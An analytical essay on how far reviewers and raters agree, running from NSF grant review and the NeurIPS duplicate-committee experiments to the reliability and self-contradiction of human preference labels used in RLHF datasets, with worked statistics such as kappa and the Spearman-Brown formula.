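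The new reviewers' average ratings correlated with those of NSF's reviewers at 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the field. With the statistician Gary Simon, the Coles then ranked the 50 proposals in each field by both sets of averages. About 25% of the proposals fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, which they called a "reversal". In their 1981 paper in *Science*, they concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and its author, and about half on "the luck of the reviewer draw". Two random rankings would produce 50% reversals, so 25% corresponds to a kappa of 0.5.

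Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that the reversals add nothing to the correlations and only dramatise them. The arithmetic bears this out. If two sets of averages follow a bell curve and have correlation $r$, the share of proposals that land in opposite halves is

$$P(\text{opposite halves}) = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.60 between the averages implies that 30% of decisions would be reversed, and a correlation of 0.66 implies 27%, close to what the Coles counted. A correlation of 0.62 and a reversal rate of more than a quarter therefore describe the same data, though the reversal rate sounds much worse.

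Harnad also doubted that these were reversals of decisions. NSF's programme directors read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings. In solid-state physics, average ratings accounted for only 70% of the variation in funding. In economics, NSF also used a panel, and the experiment did not repeat that step.

The even split between funded and unfunded proposals was artificial too. Harnad estimated that NSF had funded between 36% and 41% of new proposals in these fields in 1975. A sample with too many proposals near the cutoff would exaggerate the number of reversals, and one with too many at the extremes would understate it. The Coles maintained that NSF's real funding rate was close to 50% and that the ratings in their sample resembled those in a larger one. That makes a serious distortion less likely, though Harnad complained that they gave no data for the funding rate.

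### One reviewer and the average of four

Individual reviewers agreed with each other much less than the averages did. In solid-state physics, the variance between proposals was 24.3, and the variance between NSF's reviewers of the same proposal was about 49. Single-rater reliability was therefore 24.3 / (24.3 + 49), or 0.33. (The online copy of Harnad's article prints 24.3 as 243, evidently missing the decimal point. A variance of 243 would put the reliability at 0.83.) Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, calculated 0.32 for NSF's reviewers in this field and 0.34 for the new reviewers.

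Averaging improves matters because independent opinions partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability $R_k$ of an average of $k$ scores when one score has reliability $R$:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

With $R = 0.33$, the average of four reviews has a reliability of 0.66. If the new reviewers resemble the old ones, two such averages should also correlate at about 0.66. The formula can therefore test whether the NSF results are consistent with each other, because it uses the reliability of individual reviewers to predict how strongly the averages correlate. The following table gives these predictions for the reliabilities and numbers of reviews that Cicchetti reports, with NSF's reviewers first in each pair.

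| Field | Reliability of one reviewer | Reviews per proposal | Predicted correlation of averages | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical dynamics | 0.25 / 0.32 | 4.8 / 4.3 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Economics | 0.37 / 0.36 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Solid-state physics | 0.32 / 0.34 | 3.8 / 3.9 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The predictions are slightly high in all three fields, but with 50 proposals per field the observed correlations have standard errors of nearly 0.1, so the fit is good. Harnad had made the same point without the table. If the new reviewers were chosen without bias, the spread among reviewers of the same proposal almost determines the correlation between the averages. The correlation would rise if NSF used more reviewers. Eight would give a reliability of 0.80, and sixteen 0.89.

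Like kappa, the formula treats a shared prejudice as agreement. If every reviewer added three points for a famous laboratory, reliability would go up.

### Is the disagreement noise?

Harnad thought the phrase "luck of the draw" misdescribed science, because it suggests that reviewers who disagree are making random errors. Some disagreement is informative, and a funder might make better decisions by listening to reviewers who differ for good reasons than by recruiting reviewers who think alike.

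Jonathan and Stephen Cole gave largely compatible explanations for why reviewers disagree. Garfield (1993), in *Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4*, quotes Jonathan Cole as saying that reviewers differed "on rational grounds", such as the quality of an applicant's past work, the priority of the subject and the choice of methods. Stephen Cole, in a commentary printed with Cicchetti's article, argued that agreement is low because there is little consensus at the research frontier of any discipline. On this view, better reviewers or a better form would not help much, because the experts have not yet worked out what is true or important.

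Physicists agreed no more than economists, which is some evidence for the frontier view. If soft subject matter caused low reliability, we would expect economics to have the lowest figures in the table, but it has the highest. However, three fields are a small sample, and equally careless reviewers in all three would produce a similar pattern. A single rating from each reviewer cannot separate a considered opinion from a passing mood, since both are included in the "other variance". Separating them would require asking the same reviewers again and seeing which differences persist.

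### Two committees at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice duplicated its whole review process, including the final decision. Its 2014 programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and had both review the same submissions, about a tenth of the 1,678 received. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and help make decisions, did know, so they may have treated those papers a little more kindly.

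The chairs in 2021 ran a larger version and hid the duplicates from the area chairs too. They gave each chosen paper twice the usual number of reviewers and split the reviewers at random between two copies (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). In both years, a paper was generally accepted if either committee recommended it.

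| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The chance figures in the table come from each committee's own acceptance rate. Beygelzimer and colleagues express the 2021 result as a 35% improvement over a random baseline, which is equivalent to kappa.

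For the 2014 experiment, Cortes predicted that the two committees would disagree on 25% of papers, Lawrence predicted 20%, and the median forecast on a public prediction site was about 30%. The result was close to these forecasts and should not have surprised anyone. But people were shocked when the same result was stated another way, that each committee had rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In 2021 the figure was again about half.

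The 2021 figure slightly understates disagreement. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their first reviews, and the analysis counts each withdrawal as an agreement to reject. Beygelzimer and colleagues included these papers because authors are more likely to withdraw after bad reviews, but the 2014 table leaves out papers that did not complete the process. Without the withdrawals, disagreement in 2021 rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31. Either way, the results for the two years are too close to tell apart, since the 2014 kappa has a standard error of about 0.09. There is no sign that the conference's decisions had become noisier by 2021, when it received more than five times as many papers as in 2014.

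Reviewers often seem to agree more about bad work than about good work. Cicchetti found that for journal manuscripts, agreement ran between 44% and 66% on acceptance and between 70% and 78% on rejection. Much of that gap could come simply from rejection being more common. In the 2014 experiment, the second committee confirmed 51% of the first committee's acceptances and 82% of its rejections. Had it decided at random, it would have confirmed 27% and 73%. Both figures are about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With only two possible decisions, and the same acceptance rate on both sides, the chance-corrected figures are always identical, so a table like this cannot show that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers. (Evidence for that has to come from following what happened to the papers afterwards.)

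Raw agreement is even more misleading when a label is rare. In 2021, reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees still agreed on 96% of papers, because neither set flagged most of them. The kappa is 0.11. A company that asks raters to mark harmful answers, when few answers are harmful, could likewise report high agreement even if its raters rarely mark the same ones.

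Agreement was also close to chance on which papers to select for talks or special notice. The two sets of committees chose 29 and 25 papers, with three in common, for a kappa of 0.08. These choices depended on factors besides the reviewers' scores, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience, so they may be more a matter of taste than ordinary acceptances are.

### How much of a score reviewers share

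Some reviewers are harsh and others generous, so conference chairs usually adjust the scores before comparing papers. Cortes and Lawrence did this with a model that splits each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$ on a ten-point scale. $f_i$ is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, which Cortes and Lawrence call its objective quality. The offset $b_j$ is the reviewer's habit of scoring everything high or low. The remainder, $\epsilon_{ij}$, is the reviewer's particular opinion of this paper, plus any carelessness.

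About 6,000 overlapping scores are enough to estimate the variance of each of the three parts, although a single score cannot be split into them. Scores for the same paper by different reviewers share only $f$, and scores by the same reviewer for different papers share only $b$. The estimated variances were 1.28 for the paper, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for individual opinion. After subtracting the offset, 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the variance is common to all reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that half of a typical score is opinion that other reviewers do not share.

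They find support for this in the experiment itself, where the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. A shared part of 0.50 and a correlation of 0.55 look consistent, but the first figure describes one reviewer and the second describes averages of about three, and Cortes and Lawrence make no allowance for the averaging. By the Spearman-Brown formula, three reviewers who each have a reliability of 0.50 should produce averages that correlate at 0.75. That is three standard errors above the observed value. Running the formula backwards gives

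$$R = \frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k} = \frac{0.55}{3 - 2 \times 0.55} \approx 0.29$$

So the comparison between committees implies that reviewers share about 29% of the variance in their scores. Two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 19% to 41%, which still excludes 50%.

Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper, where half the variance in scores was common to all reviewers. The simulation predicted that a second committee would confirm about 63% of acceptances, but the real committees confirmed about 50%. Cortes and Lawrence attribute the gap to sampling error and the simplicity of the simulation, and they could be right, given how few papers were accepted. But if committees accept the top quarter of papers by average score, a correlation of 0.75 between their scores predicts 64%, and a correlation of 0.55 predicts 51%. The lower correlation is therefore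 enough to account for both the scores and the decisions.

It is less clear why the model's estimate of agreement was so much higher. One possibility is that reviewers on the same committee were not independent. They worked under the same area chair and, depending on when the chairs collected the scores, may already have discussed the paper. The model would then treat a committee's collective opinion as part of the paper's quality, although a second committee would not share it. This is another case of shared error, which duplication exposes because the second committee judges the paper separately. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the 2014 data, but agreement within a team of raters is still likely to overstate how far an independent team would agree with them.

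In 2021, the two committees' average scores for the same paper correlated at 0.575 before authors replied to the reviews and 0.586 at the end of the review process. With three reviewers per paper, these correlations imply single-rater reliabilities of 0.31 and 0.32, respectively.

Low reliability can have a benefit. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a conference is going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because then no type of paper gets rejected every time.

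### Choosing between two applications

The Dutch Research Council ran an experiment that more closely resembles a preference rater's work. Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024), in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*, analysed a 2018 competition for 800,000-euro awards in the social sciences and humanities. The council duplicated all eight panels, so two regular panellists and two "shadow" panellists scored each of the 182 applications. Half the shadow panellists saw the full proposal, and the other half saw only the applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary.

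Simsek and colleagues took pairs of applications that a shadow panellist had scored and checked whether a regular panellist ranked them in the same order. When both had read the full proposals, they agreed on 58.9% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the shadow panellist had seen only the summaries, they agreed on 55.2%, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Panellists who had both read the full proposals agreed on only 53.4% of pairs when compared on their scores for the proposal itself rather than the applicant's record.

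These percentages can be converted into correlations, which makes them comparable with the other experiments. If scores follow a bell curve and two judges' scores correlate at $r$, the share of pairs they put in the same order is

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

Agreement on 58.9% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. Dutch panellists, NeurIPS reviewers and NSF's referees in the 1970s therefore all had correlations near 0.3, even though they judged different things on different scales. The Dutch correlation for the proposal score is only 0.11, and it may not differ from zero because the 367 comparisons behind it overlap heavily.

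In the other direction, a reviewer with the 0.33 reliability of the NSF physicists would agree with a colleague on about 61% of random pairs. That is lower than the 73% agreement used earlier to illustrate a kappa of 0.46, which requires a correlation of 0.66 by this formula. But the comparison is fair only if the pairs are equally hard to judge, and proposals for a prestigious grant may differ less from one another than a good chatbot answer differs from a bad one.

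Published estimates of reviewer reliability may also be too high. *Peer Review Is Random*, a blog post about a meta-analysis of such studies, notes that the most precise ones found the lowest reliability. It takes this as evidence that journals prefer to publish studies with encouraging results, and recommends trusting only estimates below 20%. That seems too pessimistic for conferences, given the results for the 882 papers at NeurIPS. The larger studies may also have covered different kinds of journals, in which case publication bias would be only part of the explanation.

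### When every proposal is good

*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) describes a simulation of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison gave real proposals to experienced NIH reviewers and found no agreement between reviewers who scored the same proposal.

But NIH had already funded every one of these proposals, some at the first attempt and others after revision. The sample therefore lacked weak proposals, and this range restriction would have reduced agreement even among excellent reviewers. It is unclear whether it could have eliminated agreement entirely.

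Suppose the variance between proposals in the full pool is again 1, the other variance is 2, and the funder keeps a fifth of the proposals. If it picks the best fifth perfectly, the variance between the remaining proposals falls to 0.22, and reliability falls to 0.22 / 2.22, or 0.10, which could easily be mistaken for zero in a small study. But a real funder picks imperfectly. If it chooses by the average score of three such reviewers, some mediocre proposals get through and some excellent ones don't, so the variance between the remaining proposals falls only to 0.53, and reliability to 0.21.

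Range restriction is therefore a strong defence of the NIH reviewers only if earlier reviewers selected the proposals well. If NIH's first round was mostly luck, the funded proposals probably differed a good deal in quality, and the reviewers' failure to agree on them is more worrying. The experiment included no rejected proposals, so it can't show how reviewers would do on an ordinary set of applications.

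Pier and colleagues also examined the reviewers' written critiques. Each reviewer gave worse scores to proposals in which they had listed more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in the score they gave for the same number of weaknesses. Comparing two items directly removes part of this problem, since a harsh judge is harsh to both. A preference rater can therefore be more reliable than an equally perceptive reviewer, because raters don't need to share a scale.

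### A German experiment with applicants as reviewers

In its 2024 competition, the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, had 140 proposals reviewed both by other applicants and by a conventional panel. The 323 applicant-reviewers wrote 1,387 reviews, about ten for each proposal. They selected ten proposals and the panel selected eleven, but only three proposals were on both lists. *An experiment with Distributed Peer Review* (Denecke, 2025) gives the main figures, and *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the trial.

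The applicants and the panel chose three of the same proposals, whereas random selection would produce an overlap of 0.8 on average, and of three or more only about 3% of the time. The kappa for the two sets of choices is 0.23. The Volkswagen Foundation emphasises that eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the panel's final stage, which it calls a high level of agreement. If that stage means the 42 proposals the panel discussed, random selection would have put three of the ten there on average. Together, these results suggest that both groups could recognise plausible candidates but could not agree on which of them should win.

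The two groups followed different procedures, unlike the NeurIPS committees. The foundation's staff and the panel narrowed the field in stages, and panellists talked to one another. The scores that applicants gave were averaged without the extremes. In interviews, some participants thought the applicants had judged ideas and the panel had judged the quality of the proposals. So the low overlap reflects both random variation and a real difference in criteria, and one run of each procedure cannot separate the two.

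In *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford gives one of the researchers' personal view of the results. Stafford reports that even a second run of the applicants' procedure would be very unlikely to choose the same winners, because proposals would go to different reviewers. This is easy to believe, but Stafford's further claim that no number of additional reviews would ever produce a stable ranking seems too strong. If reviewers come from a fixed population, each proposal's average score must eventually stabilize, whatever the reasons for disagreement. The foundation might well need more reviewers than exist, though, and the stable average might still blend incompatible standards.

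Stafford suspects that reviewers were applying different standards, but says the proposals may also have been too close in quality to separate. Clearer instructions could help in the first case but not the second. Stafford suggests asking reviewers to identify the projects that cannot work, which they may agree on more easily.

### Paying reviewers to agree

NSF had tried using applicants as reviewers a decade earlier. In 2013 it announced a pilot for its programme on sensors, using a scheme that Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari had devised for allocating telescope time. NSF planned to put proposals into groups of 25 to 40 by subfield and have the applicants in each group review one another's work. As an added incentive, applicants whose rankings matched the consensus improved the standing of their own proposals. The programme had 131 proposals in four groups, and each applicant reviewed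 seven, according to *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016).

Rewarding applicants for matching the consensus makes sense if proposals have a true order of merit and each reviewer judges it with independent random error, which the same paper identifies as the scheme's implicit assumption. The consensus is then more accurate than most individuals, and reading carefully is a good way to match it. The reward makes less sense if the Coles and Harnad were right that reviewers can reasonably disagree, because an applicant who sees the merit of an unusual proposal then has a reason to mark it down to match the others.

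A reward of this kind can raise reliability while making the reviews worse. Suppose each reviewer's score is the sum of true quality, with variance 1, and the reviewer's independent opinion, with variance 2. The scores of any two reviewers then correlate at 0.33, and each reviewer's scores correlate with true quality at 0.58. If the reward is introduced, each reviewer might instead report the average of that score and a guess at the consensus. Everyone bases the guess on the same thing, such as the applicant's reputation, which has variance 1 and in this example is unrelated to quality. The correlation between reviewers then rises to 0.50, and each reviewer's correlation with quality falls to 0.50.

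An NSF official looking only at agreement would conclude that the incentive had worked. The example assumes that reputation is uninformative, and one that tracked quality well could improve the reports. But agreement would rise either way, so it stops being a useful measure once reviewers have a reason to agree.

Applicants who review their rivals could also mark them down. Stafford found no evidence of this in the German trial and noted that reviewers often gave top scores. Denecke's summary of the interviews mentions "some evidence of gaming". The two statements may be based on different evidence, since gaming would show up as a pattern in the scores only if it was common or crude.

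### What a split decision can reveal about one reviewer

When two committees disagree about a paper, at least one of them has made the wrong decision, if there is a right one, but the experiment does not show which. After the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues let area chairs on split papers see what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the area chair called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they conceded that the other committee was right. These responses are limited evidence of which committee erred, because they covered 99 of the 203 split papers, both sides answered for only 18, and people are poor judges of whether a position they have already taken was mistaken.

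Some of the disagreement came from borderline cases, for which it would be unfair to blame reviewers. Area chairs had noted at the time whether a decision could easily have gone the other way, and counting neighbouring decisions of that kind as agreement reduces disagreement from 23% to 16%. But in 24 cases, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions, so strong agreement within one committee did not guarantee that a second would agree.

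Sometimes a split did expose an oversight, when one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers for what it considered a fatal flaw, although one committee had accepted them. In such cases the second review only shows people where to look. They can then check the disputed point itself, such as a proof, to settle the matter and identify who was careless.

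Duplicate reviewing can also distort what it measures. In the 2021 experiment, some authors put more effort into defending the copy of their paper with the better scores, and for 50 papers they replied only to that copy's reviewers. This may be why the committees accepted 22.7% of duplicated copies but 25.8% of papers outside the experiment. A reviewer might then look too harsh because the authors never answered the objections.

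Overlapping scores do provide an estimate of each reviewer's offset, which is how harsh or lenient they are. If a reviewer scores lower than colleagues on paper after paper, the model attributes the difference to the reviewer rather than the papers. This is weak evidence at a conference, where each reviewer scores few papers. Most NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 had four. With two colleagues on each paper, the variances from Cortes and Lawrence's model imply that only about a third of the variation in apparent harshness would reflect real differences between reviewers. The rest would come from differences of opinion that happened to fall the same way. Among raters who each scored 300 items alongside a changing set of colleagues, about 97% of the variation would be real.

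Preference raters do judge that many items, but they don't give scores in a simple comparison, so harshness has no direct equivalent. An auditor could still use the same approach to estimate how much more often one rater chooses the longer answer, or the one shown first, than the other raters do. This would not reveal a habit that all the raters share.

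## Agreement and self-contradiction in preference data

Most preference labels come from one person per comparison, so most preference datasets can't be used to measure disagreement between raters. MultiPref is an exception, with four judgments per comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps one of the four judgments at random for training, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Published agreement figures come from a few datasets like MultiPref and from small sets of comparisons that developers deliberately give to more than one rater.

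The best-known figures date from the early years of RLHF. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported that OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons between summaries, and with hired labellers on 77%. The labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. If each answer wins half the time, agreement of 73%, 77% and 63% corresponds to kappas of 0.46, 0.54 and 0.26.

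Part of the gap may come from how the companies chose and instructed their raters. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers, while Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about "helpfulness" and "harmfulness". But a second group of InstructGPT labellers, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed with one another 77% of the time, so screening can't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's figure also measures agreement between two different kinds of people, and its crowdworkers may have agreed more among themselves.

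### How ties, choices and filters change the figure

Recent figures are hard to compare because each dataset counts agreement differently. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) has 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions and includes a blind second check of 5% of them. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, only one of which drew on stored facts about them. Ten of these people judged the same pairs again three days later. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) has scores from 0 to 4 for single answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people per pair to choose among six grades of preference.

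| Dataset | Who is compared | Options | Ties | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LegalRewardBench* | Different people, about 67 pairs | 2 | None in the final set | About 80% | About 0.60 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Different people | 3 | Count as a separate answer | 44% | About 0.16 at most |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days apart | 5 | A switch to a tie counts as a change | 68% | – |
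| *HelpSteer2* | Different people | 5 | Equal scores agree | – | 0.47, then 0.71 after checks (weighted) |
| Wang and colleagues | The three closest of 3 to 5 people | 6 | Not offered | – | 0.89 (weighted) |

The 44% looks terrible, but the same people avoided contradicting each other 90% of the time. If both figures cover the same comparisons, the two people chose opposite ideas in 10% of cases, and in the other 46% one of them called a tie and the other did not. Suppose half of their agreements were shared ties. Dropping every comparison with a tie would then leave 22 agreements and 10 contradictions per hundred, or 69% agreement. One set of judgements can therefore produce 44%, 69% or 90%. (The kappa of 0.16 assumes that both people used the three options in the same proportions.)

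The number of options also affects chance agreement. In Community Alignment, a large multilingual dataset, people pick the best of four answers, so chance agreement is about 25%. After correcting for chance, 60% agreement there would be equivalent to 73% between two answers. Rare labels distort raw agreement here too. *PairPref* (2026) has an extreme case in which one person approved all 200 items they checked and the other approved 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time with a kappa of 0.

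The 0.89 in the last row needs the most caution. It is a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones and behaves much like single-rater reliability. Before calculating it, Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels that agreed best for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three were still more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3.

Suppose five raters never read the answers and choose among the six options at random. At least three will always favor the same answer, so the filter never drops a pair, and the three closest labels have a weighted kappa between 0.88 and 0.89. With three random raters, the filter drops 72% of pairs and the rest have a kappa of 0.83. A kappa of 0.89 after this filter is therefore no evidence that the real raters agreed, although they were surely not guessing, since reward models trained on their labels do well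 on separate benchmarks. The share of pairs the filter removed would be more informative.

The first *HelpSteer2* figure, 0.47, describes the ratings before the vendor's checks. At least two people then reviewed every rating, and the kappa rose to 0.71. The reviewers may have corrected mistakes or made the ratings conform to one house style, and either would raise kappa. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, a statistic similar to kappa that allows any number of raters. But it also removed 15% of its samples because its annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on a winner.

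### One label against one reviewer

NeurIPS committees had a kappa of about 0.34, lower than the 0.46 of OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers, even though each committee pooled about three reviewers and a label is one person's opinion. The gap is wider when individuals are compared. The Dutch grant panellists agreed on 59% of pairs, a kappa of 0.18, and an NSF physicist would have agreed with a colleague on about 61%, a kappa of 0.22. By the formulas in the previous section, two groups of NSF reviewers would each need four members for their average scores to agree on 73% of pairs, which is about how often two individual InstructGPT labellers agreed.

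But the labellers' pairs were probably easier. In *LegalRewardBench*, more of the winning answers come from the stronger commercial models and more of the losing ones from mid-sized models. Wang and colleagues drew each pair from two of 17 models, which ranged from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters. In many such pairs, one answer is plainly worse. Two answers from the same good model are more alike, so as models improve, range restriction should reduce agreement between raters even if the raters don't change.

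### Safety researchers as preference raters

A fairer comparison would give raters something as hard to judge as a grant proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came close to this. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to 45 questions. For each question, four of them read the three proposals, scored each from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. When two proposals are compared, the one with the higher score counts as preferred.

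Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion, to avoid counting agreement reached through discussion as independent. The table shows how often a researcher and those in the other pair preferred the same proposal, grouped by that researcher's confidence and excluding ties.

| | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
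| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

The starting figure of 53% is barely better than chance. It is also nearly the same as the Dutch panellists' 53.4% when they scored the proposal and not the applicant. Experts can apparently disagree this much in either format, although the proposals behind the 53% figure all came from one model and may have been unusually similar.

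Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion, and the 68% figure is based on 65 comparisons. The final benchmark keeps only those judgements where the researcher also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That leaves 92 pairs, with estimated human agreement of 77% (a kappa of about 0.55).

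Many of the pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often nobody in the other discussion group had scored both. To estimate agreement, Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from someone in that group and checked which proposal scored higher. The two scores sometimes came from different people. They excluded seven pairs that tied. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

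The 77% may be too high, because Baig and colleagues tested their filters on the same data they then filtered. It also depends on which pairs they removed to stop a few proposals from dominating, and other choices gave between 70% and 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with that person's taste.

Even so, this filter is better than the one in HelpSteer3 because it selects on the first researcher's confidence and scores, regardless of whether the others agreed. Ten researchers scoring at random would still agree about half the time after filtering, whereas random raters in HelpSteer3 would appear to agree almost perfectly.

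A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. That matches the schedule, which allowed 150 minutes for 15 proposals. More time might have helped, since some disagreements came from misreadings.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Two raters who disagree may each be consistent, so it helps to know how often people disagree with themselves. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same answer again three days later in 51 of 75 cases. If people change about a third of their own choices, two people with identical tastes could easily disagree that often. People repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". Stronger preferences should be more stable, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

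Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in two larger datasets. In PRISM, a deliberately diverse group of people talk to chatbots and score the answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful a request is, from 0 to 100. Raters in these datasets don't choose between two answers, so the results can't be converted into the agreement rates above. The researchers used a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning to find cases where one person had scored two similar items. They called the person inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

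By that test, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). Both percentages probably overstate the problem.

The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM cases, but the answers were also identical in only 65, and came from the same model as well in only 44. A person who gives different scores to different answers may be rating them correctly. In an appendix that repeats the PRISM analysis on a larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% are inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. Loosening the threshold barely changes the rate, which would be odd if people were mainly contradicting themselves on near-repeats. The larger pool probably contains many different answers to the same prompt.

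The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of requests. Three pairs ask for the same thing in different words. In the other four, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request to be more harmful, so a careful rater should give it a higher score. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases are people who did so, by more than 15 points. (The main text and the appendix define these cases differently, but only the appendix's definition fits a total of 240.)

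A narrower count of 78 cases (11.6%) is more convincing. In 47 of them, a person's scores for two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other 31, the person scored the milder of two requests more than 15 points higher.

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 exact repeats in PRISM by likely cause:

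- In 25 cases (57%), they could see no plausible basis for a preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They call these responses non-attitudes.
- In 14 (32%), people seemed to construct a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive.
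- Four (9%) looked like misreading or confusion, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the prompt.
- One (2%) looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

These are the researchers' interpretations, as they acknowledge, and they relied partly on the kind of content to choose the category, so it is not very surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes. Some of these raters may have had a good reason to score the way they did. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), people in PRISM score a set of candidate answers to each prompt, and a plain greeting might deserve a low score beside a warmer one and a high score beside a broken one.

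### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

The paper's most consequential claim is that inconsistent raters judge requests to be less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters in half by how inconsistent they were, and the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If inconsistent raters really are too lenient, their errors don't cancel out and could make a model less cautious.

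Someone who scores everything near 100 has little room for self-contradiction, and the seven pairs partly support this objection. Two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives averaged 6 out of 100, and only 5% of people gave them scores more than 30 points apart. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, which averaged about 49, the figure was 22%. But it was 24% for the two reactor requests, which averaged 80 and 65, so closeness to the end of the scale doesn't fully explain how often people contradict themselves.

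For the claim about permissiveness, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure, which doesn't involve repeated items at all. They grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores, drawn at random}}$$

Dividing by the rater's own variance answers the simplest version of the objection. A rater who scores every request between 90 and 100 has a small numerator but also a small denominator, so the narrow range alone does not make the ratio small.

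The measure still favours strict raters, because the requests within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. For example, requests might be spread evenly from 0 to 100 in true severity, with one theme containing only those from 40 to 100. A strict rater gives 100 to everything above 40 and 0 to the rest. A lenient rater does the same with a cutoff of 70. Both apply their rule perfectly. The strict rater gives every request in the theme 100, so the variance and the ratio are both 0. The lenient rater gives half of them 100 and half 0, so the variance within the theme is 2,500. The variance of that rater's scores overall is 2,100, which makes the ratio 1.19. Ghafouri and colleagues would read that as no better than random.

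The example is artificial, but it shows that lenient raters can appear less consistent than strict raters even when no one is inconsistent. A better test would check whether lenient raters reverse themselves more often than strict raters on repeated requests that both groups score near the middle of the scale.

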